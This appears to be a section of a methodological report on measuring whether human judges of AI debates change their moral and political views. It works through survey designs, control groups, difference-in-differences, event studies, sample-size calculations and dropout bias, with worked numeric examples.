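| A | Yes | Yes | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| B | Yes | No | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| C | No | Yes | | 4.9 |
| D | No | No | | 4.5 |

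Groups B and D read no debates, and only B took the January survey. The difference between them is therefore the effect of that survey on people who don't judge:

**B − D = 4.7 − 4.5 = 0.2**

Comparing C with D gives the effect of judging on people who took no survey in January, and comparing A with B gives the effect on people who did:

**C − D = 4.9 − 4.5 = 0.4**

**A − B = 5.2 − 4.7 = 0.5**

The January survey therefore increased the effect of judging by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, C and D would probably also have averaged about 4.0 in January. D's rise to 4.5 reflects the news and anything else that affected everyone. Of the control judges' 0.7-point rise, 0.5 points therefore came from these shared influences and 0.2 from the January survey.

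The relevant effect of judging depends on how many judges the developer surveys. If it surveys all of them, A − B describes what happens to them. If it surveys a few hundred out of several thousand, C − D is a better guide to what happens to the rest, who produce most of the verdicts.

The design needs a lot of people to test whether the survey changes the effect of judging. Suppose each group has 100 people and their June answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated increase of 0.1 then has a standard error of 0.4, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9. The average effect of judging, which is 0.45 across the two comparisons, has a standard error of 0.2. Because the standard error is twice as large for the change, detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

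In groups C and D, researchers also can't see which individuals changed, adjust for January answers or check whether the people who left had different views. For a small study, it may make sense to put most people in groups A and B and use the other two groups to check for large survey effects.

The design tests the effect of only one earlier survey. By the sixth wave, judges may have become bored or memorized the questions, and comparing one earlier survey with none won't reveal that.

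### What the remedies cost

Judges may answer more honestly if a university or polling company runs the surveys. A different logo probably won't be enough if judges still believe their answers could reach the person who renews their contracts. The outside body should keep the individual answers and give the developer only group results. De Quidt and colleagues summarise five dictator-game experiments that varied either how anonymous people were or whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered gifts by about 21% on average, though some of that may reflect real changes in generosity rather than people doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

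An outside body charges a fee, and it needs a secure way to link each judge's answers to her debates. The developer also can no longer investigate an individual judge whose views have changed sharply. It would have to ask the outside body to do so, or settle for knowing that someone in the group had changed.

Hidden anchors reduce demand effects in a different way, because a judge can't easily protect her consistency on a case she doesn't recognise. Their main drawback is the working time they take. If 5% of a judge's thousand debates are repeats and each takes 11 minutes, she spends about nine hours on debates that add no new cases to the training data. The consent form can mention that some material will reappear, but a judge who earns a bonus for consistency then has a reason to keep notes. Anchors can't replace a survey, since a changed verdict may reflect a changed mix of cases or a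 new fact.

Telling a random group the hypothesis allows researchers to put limits on the bias. They can do this at the end of the final survey, after everyone has answered normally, by repeating a few questions. Half of the debate judges and half of the control judges read that the researchers expect people who see this message to report more support for speech limits than in January. The other halves read that the researchers expect no change. Suppose they then report these changes since January:

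| Expectation | Debate judges | Control judges |
|---|---|---|
| More support | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| No change | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The lowest effect of judging is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the highest is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so demand could account for part of the apparent drift but not all of it. These limits hold only if the message influences the judges at least as much as their own reasons for shading their answers. A judge who fears for her job may ignore one sentence from a researcher, and the true effect could then fall outside the limits.

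The questions add only a few minutes, but detecting a small gap takes many people. A gap of 0.6 standard deviations between two separate groups takes about 44 people in each group to detect, while a gap of 0.13 takes about 930. De Quidt and colleagues found similar gaps whether they repeated a task with the same people or used separate groups. If each person's normal and repeated answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the normal answer reduces the 930 to about 330. A study of a few hundred judges could therefore rule out strong demand but not mild demand.

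Researchers can deal with conditioning at every wave by using a refreshment sample, in which they add people who have never taken the survey and compare their answers with those of returning members, much as the GSS design allows. New control judges are fairly easy to find, but new debate judges are harder because someone who starts work in June hasn't had the five months of exposure that a judge who started in January has. The researchers therefore have to recruit a reserve in January, let its members judge debates as usual, and survey a different part of it at each wave.

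Supplying 100 fresh judges to each of five later waves would take a reserve of 500 judges, plus 500 control judges for a full comparison. A programme that employs several thousand judges could draw the 500 from its staff and pay only for the surveys and the extra control judges. A programme with 200 judges couldn't do this, but it could keep 50 of them out of every survey until the last one. That would be enough to detect a large effect of repeated surveys, but would leave only 150 judges to follow from the start.

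## Separating the effect of judging from the effect of world events

A refreshment sample shows how much repeated surveys change people's answers, but not how much the news changes them, because new and returning members have lived through the same events. Public opinion sometimes shifts a lot within days, and this could easily happen while a judge panel is running.

### Attitudes to the police in 2020

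From July 2019 to September 2020, an online survey called Nationscape interviewed about 870 Americans a day, with a new sample each week. On 25 May 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and by 27 May protests had spread across the country. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, fitted trend lines to the answers before and after 28 May and measured the jump between the two lines.

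In a correction based on 364,727 interviews, Reny and Newman put the rise in unfavourable views of the police at 0.29 points on a four-point scale, or 28% of a standard deviation. Belief that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, or 17% of a standard deviation. The figures by group come from the original version, and the correction made no meaningful difference to them:

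| Group | Rise in unfavourable views of the police | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 0.41 | Shrank within weeks, but views stayed above their earlier level for months |
| Strong Republicans | 0.17 | Faded quickly |
| White | 0.28 | Moved back towards the earlier level |
| Latino | 0.24 | Lasted longer |
| Asian | 0.21 | Lasted longer |
| Black | 0.20 | Lasted longer |

The gap between the parties is clear, but the differences between racial groups could be due to chance, because the estimates for Black and Asian respondents have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10.

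Reny and Newman also divided people by racial resentment, using a question about whether slavery and discrimination still hold Black Americans back. The rise was 0.39 among the least resentful and 0.14 among the most. However, average resentment fell by about 12% of a standard deviation at the same time, so some people had probably changed groups. Those still in the most resentful group afterwards may have been the people whose views change least. A judge panel can avoid this problem by grouping judges by the answers they gave before the event.

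Suppose a developer had surveyed 200 judges in mid-May and again in mid-June, while they judged debates about policing, and that the debates had no effect but the judges' views shifted by the same 0.28 standard deviations as everyone else's. If people's answers in the two waves correlate at 0.7, the average change has a standard error of about 0.055, so the shift would be about five times its standard error. Without control judges, the developer would have reported this shift as drift, and it would have been more than twice as large as the one X's algorithm produced in seven weeks.

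The other checks would have supported this mistake. Repeating a question two days later would have shown that the change wasn't noise. Answers to a transfer question about discrimination would have shifted too. Views of evangelicals and socialists hardly changed in the real survey, so the shift would have looked specific to the subject of the debates.

### Surveys interrupted by an unexpected event

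*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes the general method used in studies like this one. When an unexpected event happens partway through a survey, the people who answered before it are the control group for those who answer after it.

Comparing answers given before and after an event isolates its effect only if nothing else makes the later answers different (excludability). A second event in the same week would break this assumption, as would a trend that began earlier. When someone answers must also be unrelated to what they would say (ignorability). This assumption often fails because some people are harder to reach than others and so answer later.

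The European Social Survey was interviewing people in France when terrorists attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those interviewed before it. But the later group was younger, more educated and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues limited the comparison to interviews within 20 days of the attack and reweighted the two groups to make them similar. The estimate rose to 1.07, so these differences hadn't produced the result.

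Muñoz and colleagues reviewed 44 published studies and found that 40 adjusted for differences between respondents interviewed before and after the event, but only 11 checked for an earlier trend and only six tested a false date, on which no effect should appear. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million false-date tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods gave a significant result in more than 10% of these tests, instead of the expected 5%, mainly because the samples changed during the survey or opinion was already moving.

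Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, also criticise using trend lines around the date of an event. People choose when to answer, and those who respond during working hours may differ from those who respond in the evening, so the opinions recorded may not follow a smooth line even when nothing happens.

None of this seems likely to overturn the Floyd result. The jump was more than ten times its standard error, and the sample's mix of age, sex, race and party was nearly the same before and after the date. The favourability of five groups that had little to do with the protests changed by at most 6% of a standard deviation.

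A panel avoids changes in the sample because the same people answer each time, but Bertoli and colleagues point out that it risks panel conditioning. With control judges, researchers can also subtract the effect of an event without knowing which event mattered.

### The comparison in symbols

A simple model of someone's answer at a given wave is:

**view = person effect + wave effect + *d* × exposure + error**

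The person effect is whatever makes one person consistently more liberal or conservative than another. The wave effect is everything that moves all participants equally between surveys, including the news. Exposure is 1 for someone who has been judging debates and 0 for everyone else, so *d* is the effect of judging.

Subtracting each person's January answer from their June answer removes the person effect. On average, this leaves:

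**judges' change = change in wave effect + *d***

**control judges' change = change in wave effect**

Subtracting the control group's change from the judges' change gives *d*, the estimated effect of judging. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the judges move by 0.30 standard deviations and the control group by 0.22, the estimate is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, and almost three-quarters of the judges' change would have happened anyway.

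With 200 people in each group and the same correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, so that sample is too small to distinguish 0.08 from zero.

When researchers assign the groups at random, they can improve slightly on this subtraction. Suppose the judges happened to start 0.05 above the control judges and finish 0.13 above them. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, consider estimates of the form:

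**effect = gap in June − *b* × gap in January**

Difference-in-differences sets *b* to 1, which gives 0.08. But some of January's gap was probably noise that would have disappeared by June, so subtracting all of it overcorrects. If the answers are equally spread out in both waves, the most precise choice of *b* is the correlation between them. With *b* = 0.7, the estimate is 0.095 and its standard error is 8% smaller than with *b* = 1. The choice matters more for unreliable questions. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the whole gap is less precise than ignoring January.

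All of this depends on the wave effect being the same for both groups. It might not be, for several reasons.

### When judges follow the news more closely

As in the example of the online hate campaign, judges may react more strongly to events than control judges do. One reason could be that a judge who reads about policing all day also starts following news about it. Reny and Newman found no significant shift among people who took no interest in politics or followed no news. The shift was larger and lasted longer among people who watched the liberal channel MSNBC but not Fox than among those who watched Fox but not MSNBC. These are correlations, since people choose what to watch, but they suggest attention to the news matters.

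In the model, the estimate then becomes *d* plus the difference between the two groups' reactions. To estimate this difference, researchers can spread each wave over three weeks and randomly assign each person a day to answer. If an important event happens during a wave, they can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after it. The unexpected-event method makes the same comparison, but random assignment avoids the problem that harder-to-reach people answer later. Late answers should still count under the assigned day.

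Suppose judges who answer after the event score 0.35 standard deviations higher than those who answer before it, and the difference among control judges is 0.25. Judging then appears to have added 0.10 to the reaction. This comparison divides each group in two, so it will detect only large differences. It also depends on an event happening at a convenient time. Asking both groups at every wave how much news they follow is less direct, but it works in any month.

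### When the control judges were already different

If people choose whether to become judges, the two groups may react differently to the same news even if judging has no effect. The Floyd figures show how easily this could happen. On the police question, one point is almost exactly one standard deviation, so strong Democrats moved by about 0.41 standard deviations and strong Republicans by 0.17. Imagine that both groups in a study consist entirely of strong partisans:

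| Group | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 54% | 46% | 0.30 |
| Control judges | 21% | 79% | 0.22 |

The protests alone would produce the 0.08 that the earlier example attributed to judging.

In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) analyse when two self-selected groups would have changed equally without the treatment. They describe a trade-off in which the less researchers assume about why people chose the treatment, the more they must assume about how those people's views would have developed without it. A developer that recruits judges by advertisement knows little about why they applied, so it would need strong assumptions about how their opinions would have developed.

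The usual check is to survey both groups several times before judging begins. Suppose the surveys take place in July, October and January, and judging starts just after the last one. Researchers can pretend that judging began in July and estimate its "effect" by January, which should be about zero. If judges moved 0.08 further than control judges over those six months, the two groups were probably already diverging, and another 0.08 by June would not be evidence that judging caused drift.

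Passing this check isn't enough, because in the example with the partisans, both groups might have held steady all winter and separated only when the protests began. Comparing judges with control judges of the same party would remove the difference in party, but the groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Random assignment is much better because it balances all characteristics on average, including how people will react to events that haven't happened yet.

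### When control judges hear the arguments anyway

Judges may talk about their work. If a judge repeats a good argument about police funding to a friend in the control group, the friend's views may shift too, and the comparison will underestimate the effect of judging. If people in the control group pick up a fifth of the effect, a true effect of 0.10 will look like 0.08. Muñoz and colleagues think such interference is unlikely in ordinary surveys, where participants rarely know one another. It is more likely among people recruited by one company in the same town.

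Putting whole households and workplaces in the same group prevents some control judges from hearing about the debates. Researchers can check whether others have heard about them by including a harmless invented detail in the debates, such as the name of a fictional town, and asking control judges whether they recognise it. They should also ask about a few names that appear in no debate, because some people claim to recognise names they have never heard. If 12% of control judges recognise the name from the debates and 4% recognise the others, about 8% have probably heard something about the debates, though perhaps not enough to change their minds.

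Chatbots are harder to keep out of a control group. A control judge who asks a chatbot whether euthanasia is wrong may read much the same arguments as a debate judge. If both groups use chatbots equally outside the study, and this changes their views equally, the change is part of the wave effect and the subtraction removes it. The result is the effect of judging on top of ordinary chatbot use, which is probably what the developer wants to know.

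However, the two groups' chatbot use may not stay equal. Judges who have read AI arguments all day may avoid chatbots in the evening, while control judges carry on using them. Both groups should therefore report at each wave how often they discuss moral or political questions with a chatbot, and which chatbot they use. Excluding heavy users from the control group after the study begins would be a mistake, because the remaining control judges might no longer resemble the judges who read AI arguments. Instead, researchers could pay a random half of the control judges to avoid these conversations for the whole study. If the two halves' views change by similar amounts, everyday chatbot use probably isn't distorting the result much.

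### Random start dates

A developer that doesn't want to recruit hundreds of people who never judge anything can give everyone the job but randomly choose when each person starts. The people still waiting to start serve as the control group.

In this invented example, there are surveys in January, April, July and October. Three months of judging shift people's views by 0.08 standard deviations, six months by 0.12 and nine months by 0.14. A news event in May shifts everyone by 0.20. The table gives each group's total change since January:

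| Start of work | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the January survey | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| After the April survey | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| After the July survey | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In April, the people who started judging in January score 0.08 higher than everyone else. In July, the people who started in April score 0.08 higher than those still waiting to start. The design measures the effect of three months' judging twice, once in a quiet spring and once during a major news event. A July difference of 0.15 might have meant that judges were reacting more strongly to the event than the people still waiting.

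By October, everyone has started judging. The January starters are only 0.06 ahead of the July starters, but this is the difference between nine months of judging and three, so it underestimates the effect of nine months by more than half. A standard regression with person and wave effects can mix such comparisons into its result without any warning. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that when start dates are random, the standard regression still gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect, but that average may not be what the developer wants to measure. It's clearer to compare judges only with people who haven't started, and to keep a small group waiting until the study ends.

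In Roth and Sant'Anna's example, the results depended heavily on the analysis. Chicago randomised when its police officers were trained to treat the public fairly. The original study found large falls in complaints and the use of force, but Roth and Sant'Anna discovered a statistical error that had inflated them. A corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints, though it couldn't rule out a fall of up to 33%. Their own method, which makes fuller use of the random training dates, lowered that limit to 13%.

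The method also assumes that people don't change in anticipation of starting. A judge who learns in January that she will start in July might spend the spring reading about immigration to prepare. Telling people their start date only a few weeks ahead reduces this risk, but some will take another job while they wait. The researchers should keep surveying those who do and count them in their original group.

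### Random debate topics

Researchers can also randomise what each judge reads about. Suppose half the judges receive debates about policing and half receive debates about immigration, while everyone answers survey questions on both. Each judge then has a topic she hasn't debated, which serves as a comparison:

| Debates judged | Change on policing | Change on immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | 0.36 | 0.06 |
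| Immigration | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The policing debates shifted views of policing by 0.36 − 0.28 = 0.08, and the immigration debates shifted views of immigration by 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. News about the police had a large effect on both groups, and the subtraction removes it.

This design deals with several of the earlier problems. The participants all have the same job, so they have similar reasons to follow politics, worry about their contracts or grow tired of chatbots. The design costs the developer almost nothing, because every participant produces verdicts. But a judge may still pay special attention to news about her own topic.

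Its main weakness is that it subtracts any change that spreads between topics, which is the kind that matters most for value drift. Suppose the policing debates make judges more sympathetic to people who face the power of the state, and this also changes their views of immigration by half as much. If the immigration debates spread in the same way, the results would be:

| Debates judged | Change on policing | Change on immigration |
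|---|---|---|
| Policing | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Immigration | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Comparing the two groups of judges gives only 0.04 for each topic, half the true effect. The bottom row shows both the full effect of 0.08 and the 0.04 that spread to the topic each group hadn't judged. So random topics are useful alongside control judges but don't replace them. A developer that can't use control judges should at least choose topics that depend on different values.

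### A log of events

When judges' views of the police jump between two waves, it's easy to find a news event that might explain the jump, even if it didn't cause it. Nationscape was running during 15 earlier police killings of unarmed Black people, including Breonna Taylor's in March 2020, none of which set off nationwide protests at the time. Reny and Newman found little or no change in views of the police around the time of these killings. A researcher who saw an unexplained jump could still have attributed it to the nearest one.

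To prevent this, someone who hasn't seen the answers should keep a dated log of events. Each entry should name the survey questions the event might affect and predict the direction of the change. It should also record how prominent the event was, using newspaper coverage or internet searches as evidence, as Muñoz and colleagues recommend. The log should also cover changes inside the programme, such as a new debater model, a pay rise or a different mix of cases, because control judges don't experience these.

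Researchers can use the log to find where the judges and control judges may have reacted differently to the news, though it doesn't change the estimate of 0.08. If the judges' lead over the control judges appears only on questions that the log links to a major event, the judges probably reacted more strongly to that event. If the lead grows steadily through months without any important entries, the debates are a better explanation.

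### Do the busiest judges change most?

A dose-response pattern, in which people who judge more debates change more, can suggest that judging causes the change. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill used this kind of evidence in 1965 to argue that smoking causes lung cancer, noting that deaths from the disease rose steadily with the number of cigarettes people smoked each day. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) explains why such a pattern can mislead when people choose their own dose.

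Suppose some judges are open-minded and others are settled in their views. The open-minded ones enjoy the work and judge 500 debates each, while the settled ones judge 100. Judging shifts open-minded people by 0.10 standard deviations and settled people by 0.02, and in both cases the whole shift happens within the first 50 debates. The busier judges have changed by 0.08 more, but the extra 400 debates had no effect. In general:

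**difference between busy and less busy judges = effect of the extra debates on the busy judges + difference in how the two groups would respond to the smaller number**

Here that is 0.08 = 0 + 0.08. A developer that responded by limiting everyone to 100 debates would prevent no drift at all.

Control judges don't solve this problem. They show how judges' views would have changed with no debates, but not how the busy judges' views would have changed with only 100 debates. Extra baseline waves don't help either, because they take place before any judging, when the two kinds of judge may look identical.

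Researchers should assign each judge's workload at random, for example 100, 300 or 500 debates over six months. Open-minded and settled people will then be equally common at each level on average, so a larger change in values at 500 debates than at 100 would be good evidence that the extra debates caused it. Some judges won't finish, so researchers should compare them by the number of debates assigned rather than completed.

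Even if workloads are assigned at random, equal changes at all three levels wouldn't show that judging is harmless. In the example, the first 50 debates produce all of the change, so the average change would be the same at 100 and 500 debates. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with people who have judged few or no debates.

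## A worked study of debate judges, with sample sizes

Suppose a developer plans to train its systems on human verdicts about moral and political questions, and wants to know whether judging will change its judges' values. It could run the following hypothetical study. The main outcome is support for limits on offensive speech. The judges work for twelve months, and the surveys continue for six months after the judging ends.

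| Time | Judges | Answer-only group | Survey-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the work starts | First baseline survey | First baseline survey | First baseline survey |
| One month before | Second baseline survey | Second baseline survey | Second baseline survey |
| Months 1 to 12 | Ten debates a week | The same ten questions a week, without the debates | No task |
| End of months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Survey | Survey | Survey |
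| Two weeks, two months and six months after the work ends | Survey | Survey | Survey |

Nobody belongs to a group until after the second baseline survey, when the developer assigns people at random.

### Recruitment and baseline surveys

The developer advertises for people who have never judged AI debates and are willing to do any of the three tasks. It recruits from across the political spectrum and warns people in the consent form that the work may affect their moral and political views.

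Each survey includes ten transfer questions about offensive speech, a topic no debate will cover. A person's average answer to the ten is the main outcome. The questions must be worded the same way in every survey. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) planned to adjust one of their main results for people's answers from before the experiment. But their first survey asked about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, and the later ones asked about the particular chatbot each person had been using. They left the adjustment out of the main analysis because the two questions measured different things.

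Two baseline surveys predict the final answers better than one. If answers in any two waves correlate at 0.75, the average of two baseline answers will correlate with the final answer at about 0.80.

The baseline period also gives unreliable people time to leave before random assignment, when their departure can't make the groups differ. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day chatbot experiment at Google DeepMind in which 1,381 people completed the intake survey, 1,107 finished the first session and 999 finished all five. The experiment lost 274 people by the end of the first session, including 82 whom the researchers excluded for careless answers, and another 108 after it.

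After the second survey, a computer sorts the remaining people into sets of three with similar baseline scores and randomly assigns one member of each set to each group. People who live together go to the same group.

### What each comparison isolates

The judges read debates and give verdicts. The answer-only group sees the same questions and the same two proposed answers in the same order, and picks an answer without reading any arguments. The survey-only group does nothing between surveys. Both of the last two are control judges, but they control for different things:

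| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Judges − survey-only | The whole effect of the work |
| Judges − answer-only | The effect of reading the arguments and deciding who won |
| Answer-only − survey-only | The effect of thinking about the questions, seeing a changing mix of cases and working for the developer |

For example, support for speech limits might rise by 0.30 standard deviations among judges, 0.24 in the answer-only group and 0.20 in the survey-only group. The work would then have raised support by 0.10, with 0.06 from the debates and 0.04 from the questions. The remaining 0.20 would come from the news and the repeated surveys.

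A developer deciding whether to trust the judge's verdicts needs to know the whole effect, because the training signal changes by that amount whatever the cause. The developer also needs the other two comparisons to decide what to do, because less one-sided debates might reduce the 0.06 but wouldn't affect the 0.04.

### Two experiments with different controls

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys.

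At the end, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives 0.20 standard deviations lower than people who had talked to the neutral one. This comparison isolates the effect of agreement, but we need to compare chatbot users with the no-AI group to see whether using a chatbot affects satisfaction at all.

Akbulut and colleagues had no survey-only group. Their participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent, whether or not it used personal information about them. After five days, they also found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots. The researchers attribute much of this to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but participants also answered many of the same questions repeatedly, which could have contributed. A survey-only group could have answered the question about friendship, although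 it couldn't have rated a chatbot it had never used.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned a quarter of its 4,088 American participants to a control group that talked with a chatbot about travel. The rest discussed policies such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting with one of six AI models. Everyone rated the policies before and after. Half of the policy topics were about how chatbots should behave, and using a chatbot for ten minutes might change someone's mind about that whatever the conversation is about. Comparing the two groups separates this effect from the effect of discussing the policies.

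The same precaution is useful for debate judges. Someone who reads AI-written arguments every week may come to trust AI systems more, and then answer a question about AI regulation differently. The answer-only group can get similar exposure to AI writing by spending the length of a debate reading AI-written travel guides between questions. The guides have to avoid the debated subjects. Hewitt and colleagues told the control group's chatbots to discuss only travel, because people who had just answered policy questions might have brought up those policies.

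Their results on polarisation show why controls matter. The spread of opinion on each policy grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the policy conversations, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.01). Without a control group, they might have concluded that talking to AI models polarises people. But the increase was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the evidence that the conversations had an effect is only suggestive.

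Hewitt and colleagues are less careful with their main result. They compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discussed the same policies in small groups and questioned experts. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both studies. This association was significant among people who discussed policy but not among the controls, and they conclude that the policy discussions caused it. They may be right, but there were only a third as many controls, so the same association would have been harder to detect among them. A direct test of whether the association differed between the two groups would be better evidence.

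### A year of debates

Each judge decides ten debates a week for 50 weeks, or 500 debates, which takes about 92 hours at 11 minutes each. Every second week, one of the ten is a hidden anchor, a debate the judge has decided before. The surveys also contain anchor cases, which all three groups answer. Participants repeat some of these cases a few days after the second baseline survey to measure noise.

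The team reverses the speaking order for half the judges and records which cases each judge sees. The final survey ends with the test for demand effects.

The follow-up surveys should go to everyone, including people who quit early. People will have stopped at different times, so the team should also record how long ago each person judged their last debate.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before anyone judges a debate, the team publishes its analysis plan. The main analysis uses answers from month 12:

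**final answer = *a* + *b* × average baseline answer + *d* × judge + *e* × answer-only + error**

"Judge" is 1 for people assigned to judge debates and 0 for everyone else, and "answer-only" is coded the same way. The whole effect of the work is *d*, the effect of the questions is *e*, and the effect of the debates is *d* − *e*. The analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, including judges who stopped working.

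The team also labels the secondary results in the plan, since measuring 20 opinions at four surveys would give it 80 chances of a false positive. If the team wants to look for drift every quarter, it can use a method for continuous monitoring, such as the betting method. If it has three main issues instead of one, it can divide the 5% significance level by three and recruit about a third more people.

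### How small a drift the study can detect

The smallest detectable effect depends on the number of people and on how well their baseline answers predict their final ones:

**smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2(1 − *r*²)/*n*)**

*n* is the number of people in each group who complete the study, and *r* is the correlation between baseline and final answers. The result is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, as in the calculation for the scientists' repeated idea. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Baseline answers account for a share *r*² of the variation in final answers, leaving 1 − *r*² as noise.

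For example, with *r* = 0.8 and 200 people in each group, the formula gives 2.8 × √(2 × 0.36/200), or about 0.17. The table shows other cases:

| Correlation with baseline | 50 per group | 200 per group | 600 per group | Needed per group to detect 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1,176 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 564 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 298 |

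Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people. X's algorithm shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. With *r* = 0.8, a study with 200 people in each group would have about an even chance of detecting a drift of that size, and one with 50 would have about one chance in six.

Some people will also drop out. If 15% do, the developer has to recruit 664 people per group to keep 564. A 15% dropout rate may be optimistic for a whole year. *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* followed people from an online recruitment site, and 254 of 331 (77%) returned after about twelve months. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit about 735 per group.

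### Better questions instead of more people

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends making experiments like this cheaper by surveying people online from a defined list, surveying them before the treatment, averaging several questions into an index, and giving the control group an unrelated treatment, or placebo. The formula for the smallest detectable effect follows from the paper's formula for the variance of an experiment with a baseline survey.

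Some of these methods help much more in combination. In an experiment on abortion attitudes, people's answers before and after had an average correlation of 0.5 for a single question and a correlation of 0.9 for an index of several questions. By the formula, a single-question baseline reduces the required sample by 25%, while a baseline with the index reduces it by 81%. The index helps for the same reason that several anchors are better than one.

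A developer shouldn't count on 0.9, though. Many people have firm views on abortion, and opinions have more time to change over a year than during a short experiment. The worked study therefore assumes 0.8, and the team should check this figure in the baseline surveys before setting the sample size.

Broockman and colleagues estimate that all four methods together would reduce the variable cost of a typical door-to-door campaign experiment from over $1,000,000 to about $20,000. A judge study won't save nearly as much, because much of the waste in the campaign experiment comes from people who don't open the door or don't answer the phone, which is less of a problem for a developer that employs its participants.

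The placebo is still useful because it shows who in the control group opens the door. An ordinary control group gets no visit, so researchers can't tell who would have opened it. Canvassers therefore visited the control households too and talked about recycling, and the researchers compared only the people in both groups who had opened the door.

The answer-only group can serve the same purpose in the judge study. Suppose 80% of people do the work they agreed to do, and the work shifts their views by 0.10. Comparing everyone by assignment dilutes the effect to 0.08, so detecting it takes 564/0.8², or about 880 people per group. Comparing only the people who did the work in the judge and answer-only groups takes 564/0.8, or about 705 per group. However, this second comparison is valid only if the same kinds of people drop out of both groups. Reading hostile arguments about religion every week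 may put off people who would read travel guides, so the comparison by assignment should remain the main analysis.

The answer-only group is also the most expensive part of the study. A year of this work costs about $1,800 a person at $20 an hour, the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid. The developer needs the judges' verdicts anyway, but it gets no usable verdicts from the answer-only group. It could save money by making this group smaller, and with 617 judges and 200 answer-only members at the end of the study, it could still detect a debate effect of about 0.14.

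### Ten thousand verdicts from fifty judges

Fifty judges who decide 200 debates each produce 10,000 verdicts, but verdicts from the same judge are not independent. A judge who strongly values free speech, for example, will tend to vote against restrictions, so her second hundred verdicts add little to what we learned about her from the first hundred.

To measure this, let *m* be the number of verdicts from each judge and *ρ* the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge. The number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative is:

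**effective number = total verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)**

If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to 10,000/20.9, or about 480, independent ones. Asking each judge for 2,000 verdicts instead would raise this to just under 500, and adding still more verdicts per judge could never raise it above 500. Doubling the number of judges would double the equivalent number of independent verdicts.

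An analysis that ignores this will often find drift where there is none. Suppose 50 judges and 50 answer-only members each answer 200 questions, and judging has no effect. An analysis that treats the 20,000 answers as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 4.6. A test at the 5% level will then falsely detect drift about two-thirds of the time.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number for each person, such as the share of hidden anchors on which they favoured restrictions, and compare the groups on that number. Subtracting each person's earlier share from their later one removes their usual leaning. The sample is still only 50 changes per group, because someone who has become stricter will be stricter on most of the anchors.

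The debates cause a similar problem. If all the verdicts come from 20 debates, a result may depend on a few unusual ones, however many people judge them. The team should use many different debates and check whether the result holds when each one is left out in turn.

### When judges leave

Dropout reduces the sample in every group, but it does more harm when the groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose judging raises support for speech limits by 0.4 standard deviations in half of the judges and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. Out of 100 judges, 20 of those whose support rose leave because the change makes them uncomfortable. The average change among the remaining 80 is −0.1 standard deviations, and the team reports a fall in support that is due only to dropout.

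Adjusting for baseline answers doesn't help here, because both halves started with the same views. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the same warning about before-and-after comparisons that include only the people who stayed.

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84.3% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the no-AI group completed both surveys. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout between conditions (p = 0.36). But the published test statistic gives that p-value only if three groups were compared, so the test probably left out the no-AI group. If the four groups were equal in size, the difference between 84.3% and 90% would have a p-value of about 0.01.

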